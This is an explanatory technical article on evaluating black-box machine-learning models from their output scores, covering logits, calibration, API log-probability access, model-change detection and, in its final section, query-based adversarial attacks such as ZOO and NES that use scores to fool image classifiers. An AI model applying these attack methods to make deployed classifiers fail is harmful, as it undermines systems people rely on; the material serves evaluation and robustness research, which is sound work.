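# Evaluating and explaining a black-box model from its output scores

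## What a black box is and what its scores are

A black box is a system that people know only through its inputs and outputs. In machine learning, the term covers any model whose users can send it an input (a photograph, a loan application, a question) and read the response, but cannot see or cannot understand what happens in between. Many such models also give a number to every possible answer, usually a probability between 0 and 1. These numbers are the model's *scores*, and they are often the best evidence an outsider has. An *evaluator*, anyone who tests a model to reach a conclusion about it, can use them to see both whether the model made a mistake and how close it came to one.

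The idea of a black box is older than machine learning. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to it and traced it to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, may apply any voltage to the input and observe the output, and must deduce what the box contains. Engineers sometimes faced this problem in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby's experimenter first chooses which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch, then keeps a running record of both, called the *protocol*. Whatever anyone can learn about the box comes from re-coding that record.

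For today's models, an entry in the protocol is called a *query*, meaning one input sent to the model and the response to it. The same limit still applies. An evaluator who has run ten thousand queries has ten thousand input-output pairs, and any accuracy figure, chart or explanation they produce is derived from those pairs and whatever they assumed about the box beforehand.

### Why a model is opaque

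A model can be a black box for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that the model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) had also identified cases where the reader lacks the skill to understand it. Program code, for example, is opaque to someone who never learned to code, even if its owner hides nothing and any programmer could follow it. Disclosure would solve the problem of secrecy, and an expert could help the reader who can't code, but neither does much for a model too complex for even its builders to understand.

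COMPAS is a case of secrecy without much complexity. It is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula private, so defendants and judges see a result and no reasoning. Yet Rudin, drawing on earlier work with two colleagues, thinks the formula is probably not complicated. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. To the company that wrote it, then, COMPAS is presumably quite readable. (Secrecy may even reward complication, since outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a simple secret model.)

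Google published the architecture of its image classifier Inception-v3 and its more than twenty million trained weights, and anyone can download them. But nobody can fully explain from those weights why the network puts one photograph in one class and the next in another. Rudin points out that with a complicated public model, people at least know which variables it uses and what form it has, whereas outsiders may not even be able to query a secret one.

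Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on who is looking at it, and a person can also choose to treat a model as one. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) restricted themselves to querying an Inception-v3 network to learn what an outsider could do.

### From logits to scores

A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Just before the end of its computation it has one unnormalised number for each class, the *logit*. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means that the model favours the class more. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into scores that are positive and sum to one:

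$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Interfaces to language models usually return the logarithm of a score, the *log-probability*, which here is −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Each log-probability is the logit minus 2.408, the logarithm of 11.107. The differences between the logits can therefore be recovered from the scores, but the logits themselves cannot, because logits of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same three scores.

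The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the first of the three classes is correct, the margin is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420. If the second is correct, it is −0.420, and a negative margin means that the model is wrong. The evaluator has to supply the correct class, since the model returns only scores. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys twenty methods for fooling image classifiers, some of which try to reduce the margin. One of them uses the difference between log-probabilities instead, which is 1 in the example when the first class is correct. The two versions have the same sign but different sizes, so published margins are comparable only if they are computed from the same kind of number.

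If the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, the scores become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label stays the same while the margin rises to 0.750, so someone who sees only the label cannot tell the two cases apart. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely the scores match the frequency of correct answers, so a score of 0.867 does not guarantee that the model is right 87 times in a hundred.

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary may hold a hundred thousand of them or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns these logits into next-token scores. The software around the model then picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The score of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' scores, so its log-probability is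 the sum of their log-probabilities. For example, two tokens with scores of 0.665 and 0.5 make an answer with a score of about 0.333. These scores measure how much probability the model assigns to a piece of text as the continuation, not how likely the text is to be true.

Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Ashby described the same difficulty with a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict the colour of the next throw, but the probability of red holds steady, so an experimenter does better to study the probability. An evaluator with next-token scores can read the probability directly. If the correct answer is one token long and the model gives it a probability of 0.665, a single query with scores reveals that figure. An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate it by repeating the query, and after a hundred tries the estimate still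 has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives lower variance as a reason to let outside testers see log-probabilities.

### Levels of access

The model's owner decides how much of this an evaluator sees. The examples in the first three rows below are commercial products that Ilyas and colleagues described in 2018.

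| Access | What the evaluator receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | The final answer, or a ranked list of answers without numbers | Tags in Google Photos |
| Top few scores | Numbers for the highest-scoring classes only | Google Cloud Vision, with at most ten classes |
| All scores | A number for every class | Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which has two classes |
| White-box | The weights, with everything the model computes from them | A downloaded copy of Inception-v3 |
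| Documents about development | Training data, code, methods, results of internal tests | A model card, the developer's short public description |

Partial scores can still put bounds on the missing ones. For the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose the interface returns only the top class and its score of 0.665. The other two classes share the remaining 0.335, so the runner-up's score is between 0.167 and 0.335. If the top class is correct, the margin is between 0.330 and 0.498. A second score would determine both values exactly. This calculation requires scores that sum to one, and Google Cloud Vision's scores did not.

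White-box access adds the *activations*, which are the intermediate values the model computes to produce an output, and the *gradients*, which are the rates at which an output changes with each input or weight. It also lets the evaluator train the model further. Access to documents about the model is independent of white-box access, since a person may have the weights without knowing how they were produced, or the reverse. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues also treat information about a model as a separate dimension, and add the time allowed for testing as another.

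Documents can reveal design choices that would be hard to detect by querying the model. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) recall that around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Examining the training procedure might have raised this concern sooner. But the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so finding out how a particular model behaves requires access to the trained model itself.

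Attacks show most clearly how useful a model's scores are. An *attack* is a search for an allowed change to an input that makes the model fail, and the *perturbation budget* is the largest change allowed. Ilyas and colleagues write the budget as $\epsilon$ and require $\lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$, so every pixel value must change by less than $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon = 0.05$ and tried to make Inception-v3 assign each test image to a wrong class picked at random. With all scores available, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller set of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. In these tests, hiding the scores raised the median number of queries more than two hundredfold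 but did not prevent the attack.

### One term, several meanings

The names for these levels are used inconsistently, so the same interface can be a black box in one paper and a grey box in another. Ilyas and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to submit any input and receive the probabilities of all classes. In its terminology for attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise calls an attack black-box whether the attacker obtains scores, logits or only labels. Casper and colleagues, writing about audits, class sampling probabilities as *grey-box* access because they give a limited view of the system's inner workings. Cen and Alur, and Charnock and colleagues, class log-probabilities the same way.

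The difference probably comes from the models each group had in mind. An image classifier's output is the list of scores itself, while a chatbot's output is text produced from scores that the developer may or may not reveal.

"Grey-box" has other meanings too. NIST's use of the term can cover an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after an incident, uses it only for someone who has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's internals, typically a business running another company's model.

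The different meanings of "black box" can mislead readers. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, a conclusion that others dispute. They mean access without scores, and they list attacks guided by sampling probabilities among the techniques it rules out. A reader who knows the term from research on attacks would think their claim also covers evaluators who have every score. Conversely, a reader might assume that a "black-box" attack from the literature on image classifiers would work on a chatbot, when the attack may need a full list of scores that the chatbot's interface never returns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, but we can't tell from the term alone whether those evaluators saw log-probabilities.

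The choice of word can also affect how much access a developer has to give its testers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Access to log-probabilities falls in the middle level, which they match to the code's "state of the art", and plain querying falls in the lowest.

It is clearer to name the type of access by what the user can read. *Label-only access* means choosing inputs and reading only the final answer. *Score access* means choosing inputs and reading scores, but not weights, activations or gradients. *White-box access* means choosing inputs and reading all of these, including the scores. "Black box" can then keep its older sense and describe the model as its user encounters it, whatever the interface returns.

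### A small example and three questions

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show what scores can and cannot settle. Let it choose between classes A and B by the rule

$$p(A) = \sigma(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, is softmax for two classes with the second logit fixed at zero. At the point (0.5, 0.3) the logit is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so p(A) = 0.769 and p(B) = 0.231. If A is correct, the margin is 0.538. An attack that may move each input by at most 0.1 does best at (0.4, 0.4), where p(A) is still 0.690, and so it fails. Once the budget exceeds 0.3, some allowed change turns the answer to B.

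An evaluator may want to know what the model does. At (0.5, 0.3) it answers A with a score of 0.769, and more queries would show how it answers elsewhere. Many practical questions are also about what a model does. Cen and Alur give the example of a fairness rule that requires a hiring model's selection rates for two groups to differ by no more than a fixed amount. Anyone who can submit enough suitable applications can estimate those rates from the model's answers alone.

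Finding which inputs the output depends on is a separate task that requires changing one input while holding the other fixed. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers p(A) from 0.769 to 0.426 and flips the answer, while setting $x_2$ to zero raises p(A) to 0.818. Near this point, the output depends on both inputs, and more heavily on $x_1$. For the hiring model, the corresponding test would be to change only an applicant's address and see whether the score changes.

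Neither result shows the model's *mechanism*, the internal steps that lead from input to output. A program that computes $6x_1 - 2x_2$ and then halves the result before applying the sigmoid returns the same score as the example classifier at every point, so no query can distinguish them. The difference is harmless in a toy formula, but it can matter a good deal in the hiring model because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

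## Checking what the interface returns

An evaluator who plans to work from scores should first check what the interface returns. It may return all the scores, a few of them, or none. The scores may not match how often the model is right. A remote service may change the model during an evaluation without notice. Running a few test queries at the start, and repeating some of them during the evaluation, will catch many of these problems.

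### Which scores arrive

In late 2026, the strongest commercial language models mostly return no log-probabilities. At OpenAI, whether a model returns them depends on *reasoning*, the working that a model writes before its answer, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The older GPT-5.4 has the same restriction and, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, returns an error for any other request for log-probabilities.

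Two other companies' interfaces ignore requests for log-probabilities without returning an error. SpaceXSI, which runs the Grok models once sold under the name xAI, does this on grok-4.20 and newer models, which do not support log-probabilities, according to its *Inference API*. Users cannot get around this by switching off reasoning on grok-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, because those models do not allow it, according to SpaceXSI's *Model Capabilities*. Anthropic's interface for programs written for OpenAI's models also ignores the request and always leaves the log-probability field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. An evaluator therefore has to check the response for log-probabilities, because a request can succeed without returning them.

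Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models, then dropped them from newer ones within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud platform with the words "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why log-probabilities were missing (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and someone replied that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had lost them on 2.5 as well. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy and are more useful as hints about what to test. Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

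A supported feature can still fail for some requests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's score but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later found that the error no longer occurred with GPT-5.4 but still occurred with its mini version.

Anyone with the hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model and read every score. Many people instead rent access from a hosting company, which decides what scores to return. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested which endpoints return log-probabilities on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. They sent a short request to all 813 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider, and 710 answered. Of those, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities,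 including models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Azure and Fireworks gave the top five, xAI the top eight and the other providers the top twenty. The count is already out of date at least for xAI, whose available models all returned log-probabilities at the time.

When an interface returns only the highest scores, no hidden score can be higher than the lowest one returned. For example, if the top five probabilities are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the remaining tokens share a total of 0.02, and none can exceed 0.01. Recording a missing token's score as zero would be unjustified, because it could be anything up to 0.01.

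The cap does more harm when one answer can take several forms. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, asked models whether a given solution was correct and combined all the tokens that express each verdict:

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{s_{\text{yes}}}{s_{\text{yes}} + s_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{yes}}$ is the total score of the tokens that count as a yes, and $s_{\text{no}}$ is the total for a no. If "YES" has 0.50, "Yes" 0.12, "NO" 0.25 and "No" 0.03, the combined score is 0.62/0.90 = 0.689. Using only "YES" and "NO" would give 0.667. The other 0.10 belongs to tokens that mean neither yes nor no, and an evaluator should report that share too. If it were 0.99, the model would almost never answer yes or no, and the combined score would describe only those rare answers.

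Rounding matters most for small differences. At the point (0.5, 0.3), the example classifier's score for A is 0.7685. Raising $x_1$ by 0.001 increases the score to 0.7691, but an interface that rounds to two decimals returns 0.77 both times, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the input had no effect. Rounding to two decimals can also change the margin between two scores by up to 0.01, since each score may be off by 0.005, and it turns any score below 0.005 into zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Listing a few hundred returned scores and counting the distinct values is usually enough to detect rounding.

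### Scores after written reasoning

Some services do return scores for an answer that follows written reasoning, and anyone running an open-weight model can always read them. These scores are easy to misread. Once the model has written its reasoning, that text is part of the input for the next token, so the score of the answer is conditional on that particular text. The overall probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over every reasoning text $r$ that the model might have written:

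$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. In 60% of runs, the model's reasoning text argues for A and ends with a score of 0.99 for A. In the other 40%, it argues for B and ends with a score of 0.02 for A. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.602. A single query would return either 0.99 or 0.02, so the model would look nearly certain even though its answer varies between runs.

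The evaluator has to run the question many times, each with fresh reasoning, and average the results. Having the scores barely helps, because nearly all of the randomness comes from which reasoning the model writes, and the final scores carry no information about the reasoning it did not write. In this example, after a hundred runs, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points when averaging the scores and 4.9 when counting the answers.

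Setting the reasoning effort to "none" lets an evaluator read a score from one query, but if users get the model with reasoning switched on, that score is for a different configuration from the one they use.

### Estimating a missing score

When the interface returns only text, repeated queries can stand in for the scores. If $k$ of $n$ independent runs give a certain answer, the estimate of its probability is $\hat p = k/n$, and its standard error is

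$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimated probability is 5 percentage points for a true probability of 0.5, 3 points for 0.9 and 1 point for 0.01. In the last case the error is as large as the true probability, so 100 draws give a poor estimate of a rare answer's probability. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to half a point at a true probability of 0.5 takes 10,000.

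Sampling estimates the margin between two classes less precisely than it estimates either class's score, because a draw that goes to one class cannot go to the other. With $n$ draws, the variance of the estimated margin between classes with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ is $[p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2]/n$. For the three-class model with scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the estimate of the 0.420 margin between the top two classes has a standard error of 0.086 after 100 draws.

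The draws must also come from the right distribution. *Temperature* divides every logit before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and raises the top score from 0.665 to 0.867. Sampling at that temperature would estimate 0.867 instead of 0.665. Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the highest-scoring tokens needed to reach a chosen total score, then rescales their scores to sum to 1. With a total of 0.9, the third class would never be drawn, and the other two would appear with frequencies of 0.731 and 0.269.

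On recent Claude models, Anthropic's interface fixes both temperature and top-p, rejecting temperatures below 1 and any top-p other than the default of 0.99. These settings suit an evaluator because they keep the sampled frequencies close to the model's own probabilities, except for the least likely tokens. The interface also returns only one answer per request, so a hundred draws require a hundred requests. Each request should start a new conversation, because the draws are no longer independent if earlier answers are in the model's context.

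### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90% correct

A model is *calibrated* if about 90% of the answers it scores at about 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other score. The softmax function does not guarantee this. Doubling every logit raises the top scores without changing any of the answers, so the original and doubled versions cannot both be calibrated.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator collects answers whose correctness they can check, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct answers. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$,

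$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an invented set of 100 answers in three bins:

| Scores | Answers | Mean score | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

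The expected calibration error is 0.100, and the model is overconfident in every bin. With 50 answers, the share correct in the top bin has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap of 0.12 is probably real. In the bottom bin the standard error is 0.11, so the gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance gaps don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an error above zero on a small sample.

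Real errors can cancel out within a bin. The 42 correct answers in the top bin might be 25 out of 25 history questions and 17 out of 25 mathematics questions. The bin's overall accuracy of 0.84 would then be too low for history and too high for mathematics. An evaluator who cares about one kind of question should measure calibration on those questions separately.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can damage a language model's calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, the model's expected calibration error on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. Because these figures cover only one old model and one test, a current model's calibration has to be measured separately.

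Some uses of scores do not need calibration. Gulati and Wunder consider a company that can have people check only a fixed share of a model's answers and picks those with the lowest scores. The company would pick the same answers if the scores changed but kept their order. In the invented example, checking the 20 lowest-scored answers would catch 9 of the 26 errors and leave 17 among the other 80, an error rate of 21%. Checking 20 at random would leave about 26%. A rule such as "release every answer that scores above 0.9" does need calibration, because the evaluator is relying on the number itself.

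How well a score ranks answers also has to be tested. Gulati and Wunder compared the YES score with a small classifier trained on the model's activations, using three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. When 5% of answers were sent for review, the classifier caught more errors in all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. The activations therefore contained usable information about errors that was missing from the score. Gulati and Wunder also warn that a score needs to be validated again after any change to the model, so it is important to notice such changes.

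### Whether the same model answers throughout

A hosting company may update its software, fine-tune the model, or replace it with a compressed version that is cheaper to run. If that happens between two halves of an evaluation, a difference in their results may come from the change rather than from what the evaluator was testing.

The scores for the same prompt can vary even when nobody has changed anything, so comparing two scores is not enough to detect a change. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw each token's log-probability fluctuate around an average. An evaluator should repeat a few queries to measure this fluctuation, because a difference between two scores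 means little if it is no larger than the fluctuation.

To tell a real change from this noise, Chauvin and colleagues use a *permutation test*, which asks how often random regrouping of the same data would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Their method, log-probability tracking, goes as follows:

1. Send the same short prompt $N$ times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output, and record the top log-probabilities each time.
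2. If a token is missing from one response but present in others, fill in the lowest log-probability in that response, which the missing value cannot exceed.
3. For each token $i$, average its log-probabilities within each period, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $m$ tokens: $S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i |\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}|$.
5. Pool the $2N$ responses, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times.
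6. The share of random splits whose $S$ is at least as large as the original is the p-value. If it is below a threshold chosen beforehand, conclude that the two periods differ.

Suppose one token has log-probabilities of −1.40, −1.41 and −1.42 in the first period and −1.50, −1.51 and −1.52 in the second. Then $S$ is 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six values into two labelled groups of three, and only the original division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three responses per period. With ten per period, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001.

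Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise to them. Each test used ten responses per model. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a pair of different models produces a larger $S$ than a pair of identical ones; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU and 0.670 for comparing the wording of longer answers. The uncertainty ranges of the top two overlap, so the method's clearer advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers.

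The choice of prompt hardly matters. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x", probably because most changes to a model alter all of its weights and so affect its output on any prompt. The method could detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand and, in some cases, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did much worse with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

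The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They raised an alarm only when an endpoint's $S$ reached 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With a plain 5% threshold, the 24 hourly tests would have produced at least one false alarm on 71% of days, assuming the tests were independent.

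*Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) describes a test that an evaluator can check after every query. The evaluator starts with a balance of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. At each step, the evaluator compares the real response with $M$ responses from a reference copy, gives all $M+1$ responses a positive number for how suspicious they look, and multiplies the balance by $M+1$ times the real response's share of the total. If the real response gets 3 and four reference responses get 1 each, the factor is 5 × 3/7 ≈ 2.14. When nothing has changed, the factors average exactly 1, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks it.

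An alarm from log-probability tracking shows that the distribution of scores has changed but does not identify the cause, which may be a new model, a software update or different hardware. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same but their tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier alarms. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. After an alarm, the evaluator has to repeat the affected measurements or report the two periods separately.

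Finding no change is weaker evidence than finding one, because the test can miss changes. A provider could shorten the model's answers by making it more likely to stop, without affecting the first token. A provider could also falsify the scores on purpose in several ways, such as recognising the test prompt and answering it from a stored copy.

If the interface returns no log-probabilities, as with Grok 4.20 or GPT-6 Astra, the evaluator must compare answers instead, which costs more. Chauvin and colleagues ran the algebra questions at a temperature of 0.1 to keep the answers steady, but recent Claude models don't accept that setting.

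Checking whether a service runs a *particular* model, or one derived from it, requires a different test. Similar outputs are poor evidence, since Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Their test uses the order of the training data instead. Models memorize later examples somewhat better, so a descendant should give those examples higher probabilities, while an unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. The test needs the original developer's record of the training order, which few outside evaluators will have. It can work without scores if the tester estimates the probabilities from sampled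 text, but this takes more queries.

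## Measuring an attack from the scores

An attack is a search for an input that makes the model fail, and it goes faster when the evaluator can tell whether each try came closer. Scores show this because the margin changes continuously, so the evaluator can keep the changes that shrink it long before any of them causes an error. Labels rarely help, because they stay the same until the model fails.

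*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first attacks to rely on scores alone. The attack tried to change Inception-v3's label for a photograph from "bagel", which started with a score of 97.0%, to "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%. It first succeeded in round 15,227, and anyone who could see only whether the label was "grand piano" would have seen no change before then. By the end of the run, the bagel's score had dropped to about 0.6% and the piano's had risen just above it.

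### What the attack minimises

Let $f_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ for input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. An *untargeted* attack tries to cause any error at all. It looks for a changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The quantity on the left is the margin, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the change. With $p = \infty$, the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value. With $p = 2$, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change.

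A *targeted* attack tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class $t$, and minimises $\max_{k \neq t} f_k(x') - f_t(x')$ instead. Either attack succeeds when the quantity it minimises falls below zero. Suppose the scores of three classes are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the first class is correct. If an attack changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the margin is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the untargeted attack has succeeded. A targeted attack aimed at the third class has not, because its quantity is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

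Attacks normally have a second limit, on the number of queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as failed if it runs out of queries while the margin is still positive. A failed attack might therefore have succeeded if either limit had been larger.

Some attacks, such as the one in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), try to lower the correct class's score rather than its margin over the highest-scoring other class. This usually works, but the margin can grow even as the score falls. For example, if the correct class's score goes from 0.50 to 0.45 while the other two go from 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.25, the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

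Chen and colleagues compare the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of the probability to one class. If the piano's score rises tenfold, from 0.0006% to 0.006%, the difference between it and the bagel's 97% shrinks by only about 0.005 percentage points. The difference between their logarithms drops from 12.0 to 9.7, a change that is much easier to detect. Using logarithms affects how well the scores can guide the attack but not what counts as a success, since the difference has the same sign either way.

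### Finding a direction

An attack may need only four queries, as the example classifier shows. We start at (0.5, 0.3) and can move each input by up to 0.35. The first query returns a score of 0.7685 for A. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 gives 0.7738, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 instead gives 0.7667. To lower the score, we should decrease $x_1$ and increase $x_2$, a direction we can write as (−, +). For the fourth query, we move both inputs by the full 0.35 in that direction, to (0.15, 0.65), and the score falls to 0.450. The margin is now −0.100, and the label has flipped to B.

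An evaluator with label-only access would have seen the label A all three times and learned nothing about which way to change the inputs. Rounding the scores to two decimals also hides the direction, since all three become 0.77. Longer steps reveal it again, because raising $x_1$ by 0.1 gives 0.82 and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 gives 0.75. On a less regular model, however, the score may rise and fall again between two distant points, which makes the difference between their scores a poor guide to the slope at the start.

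Attacks on image classifiers use the same idea, called *finite differences*. ZOO estimates the slope for each pixel value $i$ from two queries:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the objective, $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone, and $h$ is a small step, 0.0001 in ZOO. Steps this small need precise scores, since even an interface that reports four decimals would return 0.7685 for both of the example classifier's $x_2$ queries.

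The larger difficulty is the number of inputs. An image for Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. Estimating the full gradient once takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of such estimates. Chen and colleagues updated only 128 values at a time to reduce the number of queries. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 cells and enlarged it to the size of the image, which left 3,072 values to choose. For difficult images, they then used finer patterns and concentrated on the regions that had changed most.

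With the coarse pattern, ZOO's untargeted attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries per image. A strong white-box attack fooled the model on all 150 with changes about a third as large. On two sets of much smaller images, both attacks had a 100% success rate.

*Natural evolution strategies*, or NES, takes a cheaper route to the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used it in the attack on Inception-v3 that needed a median of 11,550 queries. Instead of changing one pixel at a time, it shifts all of them at once in a random direction $u$, then in the opposite direction, and weights $u$ by the difference in score:

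$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[ f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i) \bigr]\, u_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift and $n$ is the number of directions. Real attacks use random directions, but two chosen ones keep the arithmetic simple for the example classifier. With $\sigma = 0.01$, shifting along (1, 1) gives scores of 0.7721 and 0.7649, a slope of 0.356. Shifting along (1, −1) gives 0.7756 and 0.7613, a slope of 0.712. The average of 0.356 × (1, 1) and 0.712 × (1, −1) is (0.534, −0.178), which matches the true gradient to three decimals.

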